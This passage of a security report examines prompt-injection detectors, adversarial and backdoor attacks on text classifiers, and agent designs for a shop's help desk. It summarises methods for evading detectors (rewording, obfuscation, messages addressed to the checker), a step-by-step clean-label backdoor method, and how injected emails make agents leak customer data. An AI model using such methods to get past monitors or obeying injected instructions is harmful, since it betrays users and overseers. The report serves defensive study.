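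*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024; latest version 2025), a study led by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports much better results. It tests classifiers built on generative models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. The researchers replaced the layer that predicts the next token with a classification layer, then fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples of a task, such as recognising spam.

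These classifiers help separate the effects of architecture and training. The ones built on Pythia resemble a fine-tuned encoder in that they return only labels and haven't been trained to follow instructions, but unlike an encoder, they read text in only one direction. The main attack used GCG, the gradient search described earlier, to add ten tokens to the end of a text. Before adversarial training, it succeeded more than 90% of the time on several tasks, so classifiers that aren't encoders can have this weakness too. Howe and colleagues didn't test an encoder, so their results don't show which design is weaker.

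#### What size changes

Larger models were sometimes more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model, with 7.6 million parameters, and less than 20% of the time against the largest, with about 12 billion. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. All the spam classifiers had at least 98% accuracy on unattacked email, so that accuracy did not show which were easier to attack.

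#### What training on attacks changes

In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked the current model to create 200 new examples. They then trained it on 1,000 texts drawn from the accumulated attacks and ordinary data. Five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved.

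Part of this protection carried over to other attacks. Models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker search that adds 25 tokens. The larger models kept most of their resistance when the attacker inserted the text near the end of the message instead of at the very end, but no model resisted reliably when the text came at the beginning. A scammer can put the extra text anywhere, so a shop that trains on attacks should vary the text's position as well as its wording.

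Howe and colleagues also compared how much computing power attack and defence need. For every model size they tested, the attack success rate rose when attacker and defender both doubled their computing power. The attacker's advantage was smaller for larger models, and the researchers suggest, by extrapolating this trend, that defence could eventually need less computing power than attack. Their calculation assumes that the attacker has access to the model's weights.

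### Language models under similar edits

Language models used as classifiers are also vulnerable to synonym swaps. In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) attacked two small instruction-following models without seeing their probabilities. They asked each model for several guesses and a confidence rating for each, from "lowest" to "highest". Their program then replaced up to five words, keeping the changes that lowered the stated confidence in the original answer.

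On film reviews, this attack cut the accuracy of Llama-3-8B from 90.6% to 72.7% and that of Mistral-7B from 87.9% to 71.8%. Against Llama, it changed 19.7% of the correct answers, compared with 8.4% and 9.7% for two methods that used only the labels. Asking a triage model to report its confidence can therefore help an attacker who can see the answer.

TextFooler changed about 80% of DeBERTa's correct answers on similar film reviews, but this doesn't establish that the language models are far more robust, because the attacks differed. TextFooler used the encoder's actual probabilities, while Formento and colleagues allowed only five replacements and had to rely on the probabilities the model reported. Their similarity check also accepted replacements that alter the meaning, such as "blithely" for "refreshingly" in a favourable review. A fair comparison would use the same search, the same limit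 on changes and the same access for both models.

Rewritten phishing emails had less effect on larger language models. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) used 189 phishing emails that a language model had rewritten to avoid detection. Of these, 8 got past GPT-4o (4.2%), 24 got past Claude Sonnet 4 (12.7%) and none got past Grok-3. Grok-3 also had the lowest accuracy, 88%, on a balanced mix of phishing and legitimate emails. Since it caught every rewritten phishing email, it may be flagging too many legitimate ones.

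DistilBERT's miss rate of 9.2% is between those of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, but DistilBERT was tested on different emails with different edits. These results are no reason to prefer either kind of model for catching disguised phishing. All three language models date from 2024 or 2025.

### Learning from the attacker's messages

Data poisoning, unlike the attacks described so far, changes the classifier itself. The attacker gets material into the training data and so changes what the model learns. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) treats this as a separate class of attack from misleading inputs. A shop that regularly retrains its encoder on new mail, or on labels its staff correct, gives every customer a way to add to the training data.

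A spammer might fill his spam with phrases from ordinary customer emails. Staff correctly mark the messages as spam, and the next version of the encoder, trained on those labels, may treat the phrases as signs of spam and block honest mail. A backdoor attack instead leaves the model working normally until a message contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a particular phrase, which makes the model return the label the attacker wants.

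Kirci and Gursoy studied backdoors in which all the training labels are correct. Their attack works like this:

1. Train a BERT model on the same data as the victim.
2. Among the texts that belong to the target label, find those that this model considers least likely to have it.
3. Add the trigger to those texts and leave their labels alone.
4. Wait for the victim to train on the data. The texts themselves give little reason for their label, so the victim's model learns to rely on the trigger.
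5. Put the trigger into any other text to get the target label.

Poisoning 1% to 2% of a training set of 22,500 film reviews, or 225 to 450 reviews, made the trigger work nearly every time. Accuracy on normal reviews stayed around 90%. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) tested another set of film reviews. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the trigger worked every time on BERT and RoBERTa but did not affect an LSTM, an older type of network.

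At the shop, the attacker could send vaguely worded but genuine-looking billing questions that all end with the same unusual phrase. Staff would correctly label them as billing. After the next retraining, a scam email with that phrase might go to billing too.

The number of emails the attacker needs depends on how the shop chooses its training data. If it draws a random sample from a month's 300,000 messages, he has to send about 3,000 to make up 1% of the sample. If it trains only on labels that staff have corrected, and the encoder misfiles 3% of mail, it gets 9,000 training examples a month, and he needs only about 90 emails among them to reach 1%. His vague questions are likely to end up in that set because they are the kind of message that an encoder misfiles and staff correct.

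The film-review attack was easier in one respect, because the attacker could read all the training data and choose which reviews to alter. Someone who emails the shop can only add his own messages and guess which ones will be hard for the encoder to classify. With four labels and messier text, 1% might not be enough.

Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor. In *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, poisoning 15% of the data usually lowered the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa on normal texts by less than one or two percentage points. Before retraining, the shop can limit how many examples come from one sender and search for unusual phrases that occur almost only with one label. The search would catch a repeated sign-off, but Kirci and Gursoy also tested a sentence structure and a biblical style as triggers, and texts with these triggers may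 have no phrase in common.

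## Encoders as filters in front of a language model

The shop could keep its language model for reading and answering mail, and put an encoder in front of it to detect injections. The encoder doesn't follow instructions, so nobody can tell it to pass a message. But it has to recognise every text that would make the language model misbehave, and published detectors recognise only some of them.

### How developers train and place a detector

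A developer trains an injection detector like any other fine-tuned encoder, on labelled examples of harmless texts and injections. The hard part is finding examples that resemble the mail it will screen. For *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) assembled 20,000 examples, about half of them injections. The harmless half included chatbot questions and requests from applications, in which a developer's prompt comes before somebody else's text. They made injections by adding instructions to harmless application requests, using templates like those in the email tests described earlier, such as a command to ignore what came before. They also included attacks that people had written for a public hacking contest. The phrases linking the added instructions to the original text differed between the training and test sets, so a detector couldn't do well just by memorising them.

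The trained detector estimates the probability that each message is an attack, and the program blocks the message if that probability reaches a threshold. The usual threshold of 0.5 gives false alarms and missed attacks equal weight. Jacob and colleagues instead choose a tolerable false positive rate and look for the threshold that produces it. They set the threshold using their test data, which a company can't do with mail it hasn't received yet, and they recommend using separate validation data in future.

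The shop would run the detector in its own program before each call to the language model. The detector would have to check everything an outsider could have written, including the delivery note in an order record. A model provider can also screen all its customers' traffic, but must then avoid false alarms on a huge volume of ordinary chat.

In *Domain-specific prompt injection detection*, Hull and Capitella of the security company WithSecure trained a detector specifically for CVs. They first built a recruiting assistant and showed that one hostile job application could make it leak every applicant's contact details through an image URL. They then fine-tuned DistilBERT on ordinary CVs, injections, and CVs containing injections. After the last round of training, the detector had an accuracy of 82.5% and caught 77.5% of the injections.

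The published scores are consistent with a test on only 80 texts, in which the detector caught 31 of 40 injections and flagged 5 of 40 harmless texts. With a false positive rate of 12.5%, it would stop about 1,250 of the shop's messages a day. Hull and Capitella used a threshold of 0.95 in the application to reduce false alarms, but they don't report error rates at that setting. In informal tests, the detector recognised injections in several languages besides English, but it also flagged the sentence "This is a test". Since that sentence looks nothing like a CV, the detector may have partly learned to flag any text that isn't a CV.

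### Recognising what would move a different model

An attack gets through when the encoder detector scores a message below its threshold and the agent follows the instructions in that message. The detector is trained on labelled examples, without data on how the agent would respond to them. The agent is usually a much larger model and may be able to interpret languages, codes and hints that the detector can't.

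*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested what three published encoder detectors react to. The detectors were ProtectAI-v2, a fine-tuned DeBERTa from ProtectAI, and the 86-million and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Biswas used them to score instructions that would change a model's task but contained nothing harmful, first alone and then inside a document.

ProtectAI-v2 gave these instructions an average attack probability of 0.52 on their own and 0.07 inside a document. Both Prompt Guard 2 models gave them less than 0.05 in either case. ProtectAI-v2's score dropped because of the coherent text around the instruction, not the added length. The score was 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text and 0.60 with 600 characters of meaningless padding. An attacker who writes an otherwise normal email already provides coherent text.

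Biswas then tried 210 injections on a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 41% of them worked. Of the successful injections, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 had let through 60%, the smaller version 97%, and ProtectAI-v2 64%.

Attempts to get an improper refund pose the same problem, because a detector can't identify a request for $80 as improper without the shop's $50 refund limit.

### Ten attacks among 10,000 messages

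Suppose 10 of the shop's 10,000 daily messages are attacks. If π is the share of attacks in the mail, r the share of attacks that the detector catches and f its false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

With π = 0.001, two invented detectors would give these daily results:

| | Catches 95%, flags 1% of harmless mail | Catches 60%, flags 0.1% of harmless mail |
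|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 9.5 | 6 |
| Attacks missed | 0.5 | 4 |
| False alarms | about 100 | about 10 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 9% | 38% |

The more sensitive detector catches 3.5 more attacks a day, but staff must review about 93 more messages. At two minutes each, that is almost an hour of work for every extra attack caught. This might be worthwhile if the agent can show customer records to strangers, but probably not if it can only draft replies for a clerk. If the program deletes flagged messages without review, about 100 customers a day get no answer.

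When ten of every eleven flagged messages turn out to be harmless, clerks are also likely to start releasing messages without reading them properly.

### Detection at a fixed false positive rate

The invented detectors resemble a real one at two different thresholds. The table shows the share of attacks that several detectors caught in Jacob and colleagues' test.

| Detector | Underlying model | Parameters | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 0.1% |
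|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard, Meta's earlier detector | multilingual DeBERTa | 279 million | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | DeBERTa | 184 million | 2.0% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | DeBERTa | 184 million | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| PromptShield | DeBERTa | 184 million | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| PromptShield | FLAN-T5-base | 223 million | 70.7% | 34.7% |
| PromptShield | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 94.8% | 65.3% |

The best PromptShield detector is a fine-tuned Llama model, which is generative. At a 1% false positive rate, it would catch nine or ten of the shop's ten attacks, while the DeBERTa encoder trained on the same examples would catch about four. The Llama model is more than 40 times as large, so the difference may be due to size rather than architecture. FLAN-T5-base, a generative model close to DeBERTa in size, caught far more attacks than DeBERTa at a 1% false positive rate, but only slightly more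 at 0.1%.

PromptShield has an advantage over the other detectors here because its training and test attacks use the same methods. PromptGuard had a similar advantage in Meta's own tests. Meta reported that it caught 71% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 12.8% here.

Many papers instead report the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless text, which is 0.5 for guessing. A high AUC doesn't guarantee good detection at a low false positive rate. PromptGuard had a higher AUC than InjecGuard (0.874 against 0.765) but caught fewer attacks at a 1% false positive rate. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, a 2026 evaluation of several detector families, also found that the models that scored best on such ranking measures weren't always the best at low false positive rates. No family was best on every test set in the evaluation.

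#### Prompt Guard 2, Jev and a language-model judge

A language-model judge is a generative model prompted to check whether a message contains an injection. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compared a GPT-5.5 judge with Prompt Guard 2 and TypeSafe's Jev on 47,611 texts.

| Detector | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives | Missed at threshold 0.5 | False positives at threshold 0.5 | Average delay |
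|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.757 | 1.2% | 93.2% | 10.0% | 0.04 seconds |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.714 | 0.9% | 90.8% | 14.3% | 0.05 seconds |
| Jev | 0.871 | 12.5% | 64.9% | 4.8% | 0.19 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 judge | 0.897 | 8.4% | 17.1% | 13.0% | 3.89 seconds |

At a 1% false positive rate, Prompt Guard 2 caught no more than 1% of attacks, which is what flagging messages at random would catch. The judge separated attacks from harmless texts best overall, but it also caught few attacks at that rate.

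All four detectors would probably perform better on a help desk's mail than these figures suggest. About 86% of the attacks came from BIPIA, a collection of instructions hidden in documents. Biswas left out several BIPIA categories because they consist of harmless requests, such as recommending a book, which a detector may be right to let through. Lan and colleagues don't mention leaving any out. Nearly all their harmless texts came from a benchmark designed to include difficult ones.

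Language models vary widely as judges. *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) tested three small models on 5,000 attack emails from the LLMail-Inject competition and 330 harmless prompts containing words typical of injections. Gemma-3-12B recognised 95.7% of the attacks but wrongly flagged 41.5% of the harmless prompts. Phi-4-mini flagged only 0.9% of the harmless prompts but recognised just 17.4% of the attacks. When one model argued that the input was an attack and another argued that it was harmless before Gemma decided, false alarms fell to 26.4%, but detection also fell to 73.8%.

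#### Embedding classifiers

An embedding classifier turns a message into a vector, then classifies the vector with a simpler model. Ayub and Majumdar (2024), in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, trained several on 467,057 prompts, 24% of them malicious. The best used OpenAI's embeddings and a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It had an AUC of 0.764, compared with 0.50 to 0.53 for three published DeBERTa detectors.

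The same paper lists recalls of 0.91 to 0.99 and precisions of about 0.76 for those DeBERTa detectors. These scores seem to measure how well the detectors identified harmless prompts, although such scores normally measure how well they identify attacks. 76% of the prompts were harmless, which matches the precision, and a detector with such scores on attacks would have an AUC far above 0.5. Recall would then be the share of harmless prompts that a detector passed, and precision the share of passed prompts that were harmless. On this reading, the detectors passed nearly everything, including most of the attacks.

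Ayub and Majumdar tested only direct injections and didn't report a detection rate at a fixed low false positive rate. Their result suggests that an embedding classifier is worth trying, but doesn't show that it would beat Prompt Guard 2 on email.

### Delay and cost

The judge took almost 90 times as long as Prompt Guard 2, but Lan and colleagues ran Prompt Guard 2 on local hardware and reached the judge over the internet, so the judge's time includes network delay as well as computation. A four-second delay matters in a chat window, but not for an email that the customer expects to be answered within hours.

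Computing costs are probably a minor concern for the shop too. At an assumed price of $0.002 per message, a judge would cost $20 a day for 10,000 messages. Reviewing 100 false alarms at two minutes each would take a clerk 3 hours and 20 minutes. A cheaper detector therefore saves money only if it doesn't produce many more false alarms. Both an encoder and a small judge can run on the shop's own computers, which avoids sending customers' messages to another company.

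### Thresholds on unfamiliar mail

A false positive rate measured on one dataset may not hold on another. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in a direct-injection dataset, then kept that threshold for BIPIA's emails and tables. Biswas also used Qwen2.5-7B as a judge, with its threshold set the same way. The attacks in the table below are 150 injections that change what the model outputs, for example by making it answer in another language or in emoji.

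| Detector | Harmless documents flagged | Attacks missed | Attacks missed after resetting to 1% false positives | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 39.7% | 69.3% | 99.3% | 0.42 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 14.5% | 69.3% | 96.0% | 0.63 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 2.7% | 96.7% | 100% | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | 0.1% | 80.5% | not reported | 0.91 |

With the original thresholds, the judge missed more attacks than two of the encoders did. But it flagged almost no harmless documents, while those two flagged many. Its high AUC suggests that it would catch far more attacks with a lower threshold. No threshold would work well for the encoders, because they gave attacks and harmless documents similar scores. The median text was only 19 tokens long, so the percentages may differ for typical support emails.

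Longer messages can also raise the false positive rate. A detector with a 512-token limit can split a long email into windows, score each one and keep the highest score. If each harmless window has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, a harmless email with four independent windows has a 3.9% chance (1 − 0.99⁴). *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports this effect in a detector called DeFuse. Its AUC was at least 0.9996 on emails of 100 to 500 words and 0.9978 at 2,000 words, but at a fixed threshold of 0.5 its false positive rate rose with length. The shop could set separate thresholds for short and long messages.

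Different thresholds also make published scores hard to compare. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tuned thresholds for its own detectors but ran Prompt Guard 2 at 0.5, and it warns against comparing false positive rates or detection rates between the two groups.

#### Sending doubtful messages to a judge

A fast encoder could decide the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a judge, but this compromise has the same problem as the confidence gates described earlier. The encoder often scores the attacks it misses as clearly safe, so they don't reach the judge. In Biswas's tests, the detectors gave the attacks they missed an average attack probability of only 0.001 to 0.007.

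Lan and colleagues measured how many messages the encoder would have to pass on to the judge. With the larger Prompt Guard 2 in front, the judge had to review at least 91.9% of all texts for the combined system to miss no more than 1% of attacks. The system then blocked 40.6% of the harmless texts. Rescaling the encoder's probabilities made them less extreme but left their order unchanged, so the same texts went to the judge. Jev, which TypeSafe trains to return reliable probabilities, still needed the judge for 92.6% of texts.

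The judge's threshold contributed to the false alarms. It was chosen to miss as few attacks as possible, and on the data used to choose it, the judge caught every attack but flagged 98.6% of the harmless texts. A less strict threshold would block fewer customers and miss more attacks.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who has a 5% chance of passing the detector with each message has a chance of

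1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

of passing at least once in 20 attempts, if the attempts are independent. They usually aren't. An encoder gives an identical email the same score every time, so the attacker has to change the text, and small variations on one idea are likely to get similar scores. That lowers the chance for a careless attacker.

A careful attacker can use feedback to get past the detector more often. If the shop's agent answers every message that passes, the attacker learns from each reply that the wording worked. With a public detector such as Prompt Guard 2, the attacker can also test messages on their own copy before sending any.

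Passing the detector is only the first hurdle, because the agent must also follow the injected instructions. The LLMail-Inject competition tested both steps together.

### The LLMail-Inject competition

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, describe a public contest to attack a simulated email assistant. It ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. The 839 participants made 461,640 attempts, which included 208,095 different texts. Each attempt went as follows:

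1. The participant wrote an email, knowing what the simulated user would ask and which defence was in place.
2. The assistant either read the most recent emails or searched the mailbox for a topic. In the search levels, the hostile email had to be among the ten closest matches.
3. The defence checked the email or changed how the model received it.
4. The model, Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini, answered the user and could call a tool for sending mail.
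5. The attempt succeeded if the model sent a message with the right content to the attacker's address and the defence raised no alarm. On the hardest level, the message had to contain a profit forecast from another email.

Participants couldn't see the assistant's answer, but they learned which of these steps had succeeded and could try again without penalty.

The organisers used four defences, separately and in combination. Spotlighting marks the email text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. Prompt Shield is a Microsoft detector, unrelated to PromptShield, whose design is undisclosed. TaskTracker checks for changes in a language model's internal activations after it reads the email. The fourth defence was a language-model judge. The organisers aimed to keep each detector's false positive rate below 5% on their calibration texts.

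About 29,000 different texts, or 14% of the total, made the model call the tool correctly. About 3,000 of these, or 1.4% of the total, also got past the defence. Combining defences made attacks considerably less successful.

The text classifiers recognised 60% to 68% of attacks, while the judge recognised 99.4%. The judge was also clearly harder to get past, as participants needed five to six times as many attempts against it as against the classifiers. That advantage is much smaller than the difference in missed attacks, since the classifiers missed more than 50 times as many as the judge. People who can try repeatedly get better at finding the few wordings a detector misses.

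Some successful attack emails read like ordinary office mail, such as a friendly note reminding a colleague to send a confirmation that the boss was waiting for. By comparison, attacks in AgentDojo, which uses simple templates, reportedly succeed only 8% of the time when a basic BERT detector screens the input.

For the second phase, the organisers updated Prompt Shield and the judge's prompt, and blocked earlier attacks and their paraphrases. Participants still found new attacks. Both of the contest's language models are old, but the attacks succeeded 47% of the time when replayed against GPT-5 mini after the contest. A language model also wrote 500 new attacks from a list of the techniques that had worked, and 90 of them succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2.

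### Attacks designed against the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, including filters, with methods adapted to each. Their automated attacks improve their wording round by round, much like the searches described earlier. In one version, a language model rewrites the most successful texts, and in another, the program also trains the model that writes the attacks. More than 500 people took part in a separate attack competition.

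The attacks got past all 12 defences, and their success rate was above 90% against most of them. The original studies had mostly reported success rates near zero.

Two prompting defences, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching (which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text), allowed as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks to succeed. The search raised the success rate to more than 95% against both, and human participants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. One successful text presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before serving the user, much like the forged mailbox faults, whose success detectors hardly reduced. RPO, a prompt optimised to stop jailbreaks, failed against 96% to 98% of automated attacks.

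The researchers also broke defences that train the model on attacks, including StruQ and a newer version of SecAlign. They warn against ranking the 12 defences by their results, because the tests differed.

The attackers had large computing budgets and, depending on the test, could see a model's outputs, its scores or its weights. Someone who emails the shop has much less computing power and less access to the model. Nasr and colleagues defend testing against these stronger attackers by arguing that a defence isn't secure if a day of computing on rented hardware can break it.

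#### Rewriting an injection in ordinary prose

Biswas tested a much weaker attack on encoder detectors. A language model rewrote each of 91 injections in four ways as normal document text, and the attack used the version that the detector scored lowest. The share of injections that got past the detector rose from 59.3% to 98.9% for the larger Prompt Guard 2 and from 64.8% to 86.8% for ProtectAI-v2.

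The milder wording also worked less well on the target model, Qwen2.5-3B. The original injections succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the versions selected against Prompt Guard 2 and 19.8% for those selected against ProtectAI-v2. The share of attacks that both passed the detector and worked was 15.4% for Prompt Guard 2 and 16.5% for ProtectAI-v2.

Those rates are lower than the ones Biswas found without any rewriting. In the full set of 210 injections, 23% passed Prompt Guard 2 and worked on the same model, and 29% did so with ProtectAI-v2. The sets differ, but an attacker would apparently do worse by rewriting every injection than by rewriting only those the detector catches. Biswas's attack program also did not check whether the target still followed the rewritten injection, so the results probably underestimate what an attacker whose program did could achieve.

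#### Obfuscated text

An attacker can also disguise an injection with lookalike letters, invisible characters, emoji or stray punctuation. In *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, Mashaido and Das (2026) trained three BERT-type encoders to sort prompts into four classes, including obfuscated text. All three were 99.3% or 99.4% accurate.

Mashaido and Das argue that this accuracy hides a weakness. They measured distances between the vectors that DistilBERT computed for different prompts. The average distance between a clean prompt and an obfuscated one was 24.3, but the closest pair was 1.02 apart, less than the typical distance between two clean prompts (1.71). An attacker might be able to find obfuscated prompts that the encoder can't tell from clean ones.

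The study doesn't demonstrate such an attack. The prompts came from templates, and the encoders had trained on the same kinds of disguise that appeared in the test. Mashaido and Das say the overlap occurs even where the predictions are correct, but they don't report whether the closest prompts were among the 0.7% that DistilBERT got wrong. They also didn't check whether a language model would still follow the disguised instructions.

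### Whether encoders are harder to evade than judges

One test favours the encoders. Biswas took about 210 attacks and added a short text to each, addressed to whatever was checking it, that claimed the content was safe. The judge's miss rate rose from 70.8% to 80.9%, while the miss rate fell from 55.7% to 4.3% for the larger Prompt Guard 2 and from 68.1% to 18.6% for ProtectAI-v2. Neither encoder missed any attack that it had caught without the added text.

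A judge can follow instructions in the text it is checking, and this test confirms that the weakness matters in practice. According to Biswas, the encoders improved because the added text was full of commands and so resembled the injections they had learned to flag. An attacker who knows that an encoder is screening the mail would leave that text out.

The LLMail-Inject results suggest the opposite, since participants needed several times more attempts to get past the judge than to get past Prompt Shield. But Prompt Shield's design is secret, so it may not be an encoder. Biswas didn't try the paraphrase attack on the judge. Hu and colleagues lowered Jev's jailbreak score with an argument about the answer format, but Jev may not be an encoder either.

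None of these studies shows that encoder detectors are generally harder to evade than language-model judges. To show this, researchers would have to give the attacker the same number of attempts and the same feedback against both, set both to the same false positive rate on the same mail, and count only attacks that still work on the agent.

### The case for a filter as one layer

People who build detectors rarely claim that a detector is enough on its own. Meta uses its filter system in production. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) presents that system as a "final layer of defense" for agents, because no method reliably prevents injections altogether. Hull and Capitella call their classifier one piece of a larger defence, and recommend also treating the language model as untrusted, limiting its tools and controlling where its output can load images from. Jacob and colleagues argue that detectors are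 practical because a company can put one in front of an existing model without retraining the model.

Even an imperfect filter can reduce the number of successful attacks. In the earlier example, an attacker who sent 1,000 emails with a success rate of 0.2% each had an 86% chance of at least one success. If a detector stops 60% of attacks, the success rate per email falls to 0.08% and the chance of at least one success falls to 55%. If it stops 95%, that chance is about 10%.

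This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that attacks that pass the detector are no more dangerous than those it stops. The evidence on the second assumption is fairly encouraging. In Biswas's tests, attacks the detectors missed succeeded about as often as attacks they caught. In LLMail-Inject, detected attacks made the model call the tool much more often than undetected ones. Instructions direct enough to make the agent act may also be easier to recognise.

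Nasr and colleagues' results limit this argument. A determined attacker searches for texts that both pass the filter and change the agent's behavior, so the average rates no longer apply. A filter is therefore mainly useful against people who send known attacks or give up after a few attempts. They may send most of the hostile mail a shop receives, but the most serious theft is likely to come from someone more persistent.

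Adding a second detector can also increase false alarms. If the shop blocks a message whenever either detector flags it, and each has a 1% false positive rate on the shop's mail, between 100 and 200 harmless messages a day will need review. The total is closest to 200 when the detectors make different mistakes, which is also when the second is most likely to catch attacks the first misses.

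## Choosing and testing a design for a mailbox or help desk

Filters and well-trained models both let some attacks through, so the shop should plan for some to succeed. It can first list every decision that follows from an incoming email and the worst result of getting each one wrong. It can then give each decision to the least powerful component that can make it well, and test the whole system before customers use it.

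### Decisions and their worst results

| Decision | Worst result of an error | What or who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Which queue a message joins | A clerk spends two minutes moving it | Encoder |
| Whether a message is spam | An honest complaint goes unread | Encoder, with a clerk skimming the spam folder |
| Whose records the system opens | A stranger learns a customer's address | Fixed rule |
| Where a reply goes | A stranger receives a customer's data | Fixed rule |
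| Whether a customer paid twice | A wrongful refund of up to $50 | Fixed rule that reads the payment records |
| Whether a lamp arrived cracked | A wrongful refund of up to $50 | Person |
| Whether to close an account | A customer loses the account | Fixed rule that makes the customer log in and confirm |
| What to write in an unusual reply | A false promise in the shop's name | Language model without tools |
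| Which steps an employee's request needs | Private data leaves the company | Language model with tools |

Fixed rules come first because even a well-worded email can't change a payment record. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (2026) reports tests of comments that swayed typed decision models without changing any fact of the case. On locally run models, no prompt defence blocked more than 52% of the successful attacks. A gate that checked where the facts came from blocked all of them but let authorised changes of fact through.

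An encoder suits decisions for which staff have already labelled thousands of examples and where mistakes do little harm. A language model without tools can write the replies that no template covers. If it sees only one customer's message and records, and the program sends its reply only to that customer, it can't leak anyone else's data. The shop should reserve a language model with tools for requests from its own employees, and have a person decide claims that no record can settle.

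### Three designs for the shop

Two emails show how the designs differ. The first, an injected email, asks why a lamp flickers but also contains a passage that looks like a notice from the shop's order system, with an instruction to add the address from another customer's order to the agent's reply. The second, a false claim, is from a customer whose $45 lamp arrived intact, but who writes that it arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

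#### One agent that does everything

The agent reads the injected email and looks up the sender's order. If it also follows the false notice, it looks up the other order and sends the address to the attacker in its reply. The lookup tool accepts any order number, so only the model's resistance to the injection prevents the leak.

When the agent receives the false claim, it finds that the lamp was delivered and cost less than the refund limit, so it pays the refund. A model that resists injections better would probably pay it too.

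#### An encoder that routes and an agent that replies

The encoder correctly files the injected email under technical. The agent for that queue then reads the full text, including the false notice, and can still leak the address. Giving each queue's agent only the tools it needs helps somewhat, since the technical agent then can't pay refunds, but this attack needs only a lookup and a reply.

Routing sends a false claim to the billing agent, which pays it. Routing also creates a new vulnerability, because attackers can word an email to get the billing label and reach the agent with the refund tool.

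#### An encoder whose label alone reaches the component that can act

The encoder again returns "technical" for the injected email. An ordinary program finds the account that matches the sender's address, opens its orders, picks the standard advice for that lamp and sends it to the address on file. No component that can look up orders receives the false notice. The notice might change the label, and then the attacker gets the wrong advice or a clerk has to move the message.

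For the false claim, the "billing" label makes the program check that the order exists, that the carrier delivered it and that nobody has already refunded it. The program then asks for a photograph and passes the claim to a clerk. A dishonest customer can send a picture of another broken lamp, so this design makes lying take more work but doesn't detect the lie.

The design has a few gaps that the shop must close in code. If the program takes an order number from the email, it must check that the order belongs to the sender's account. If it sends replies only to the address on file, someone who forges a customer's address receives nothing. If a language model later writes a reply from the order record, it should get the price and delivery status but not the delivery note, because a customer wrote it.

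The main cost is labour. If a mailbox receives 10,000 messages a day and standard replies fit 60% of them, clerks must answer the other 4,000. At three minutes each, that takes 200 hours, or 25 full-time clerks. If a language model without tools drafts these replies and a clerk needs one minute to check each draft, the work falls to about 67 hours. A hostile email can then distort the draft reply to its sender, but it can't make the model open another customer's order.

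### Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

The label-only design works because the shop knows in advance what each label requires. An employee's requests can need different steps every time. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, is meant for this kind of work, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain its workings in *CaMeLoT*. Suppose an employee asks it to find the carrier's latest email about an order and tell the customer the new delivery date:

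1. A planning model reads the employee's request, but no email. It writes a short program that fetches the carrier's email, extracts the date, takes the customer's address from the order record and sends a message.
2. An interpreter runs the program. To get the date, it gives the carrier's email to a second model, which has no tools.
3. The interpreter stores the date with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
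4. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tags on the arguments and allows or blocks the call.

An injection in the carrier's email can make the second model return a false date, but it can't add a step to the program, and a suitable policy stops it from supplying the recipient.

#### Security and lost tasks

CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in standard tests. None of the fixed attacks that He and colleagues ran on AgentDojo succeeded against it, and *SecureClaw* (2026) reports no successful attacks in 629 attacked runs. But CaMeL also fails many legitimate tasks. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) gives results for AgentDojo's workplace chat tasks with newer models, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran the banking tasks in *The LLMbda Calculus*.

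| Test | Honest tasks completed with CaMeL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | 58% with no defence |
| He and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | 37% | 60% with no defence |
| *SecureClaw* | 29 of 97 | 59 of 97 with SecureClaw |
| *Language-Based Agent Control*, Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 of 21 | 16 of 21 with CaMeL's policies off |
| *Language-Based Agent Control*, GPT-5.4 | 5 of 21 | 17 of 21 with CaMeL's policies off |
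| Garby and colleagues | 18 of 48 | about twice as many with CaMeL's policies off |

In the last three rows, most of the loss seems to come from the policies, not from separating the models. Separation alone stops many attacks. Of the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking tests, 97 require a tool call that a legitimate plan would never contain. The other 47 can succeed using only the planned calls, so stopping them depends on the policies.

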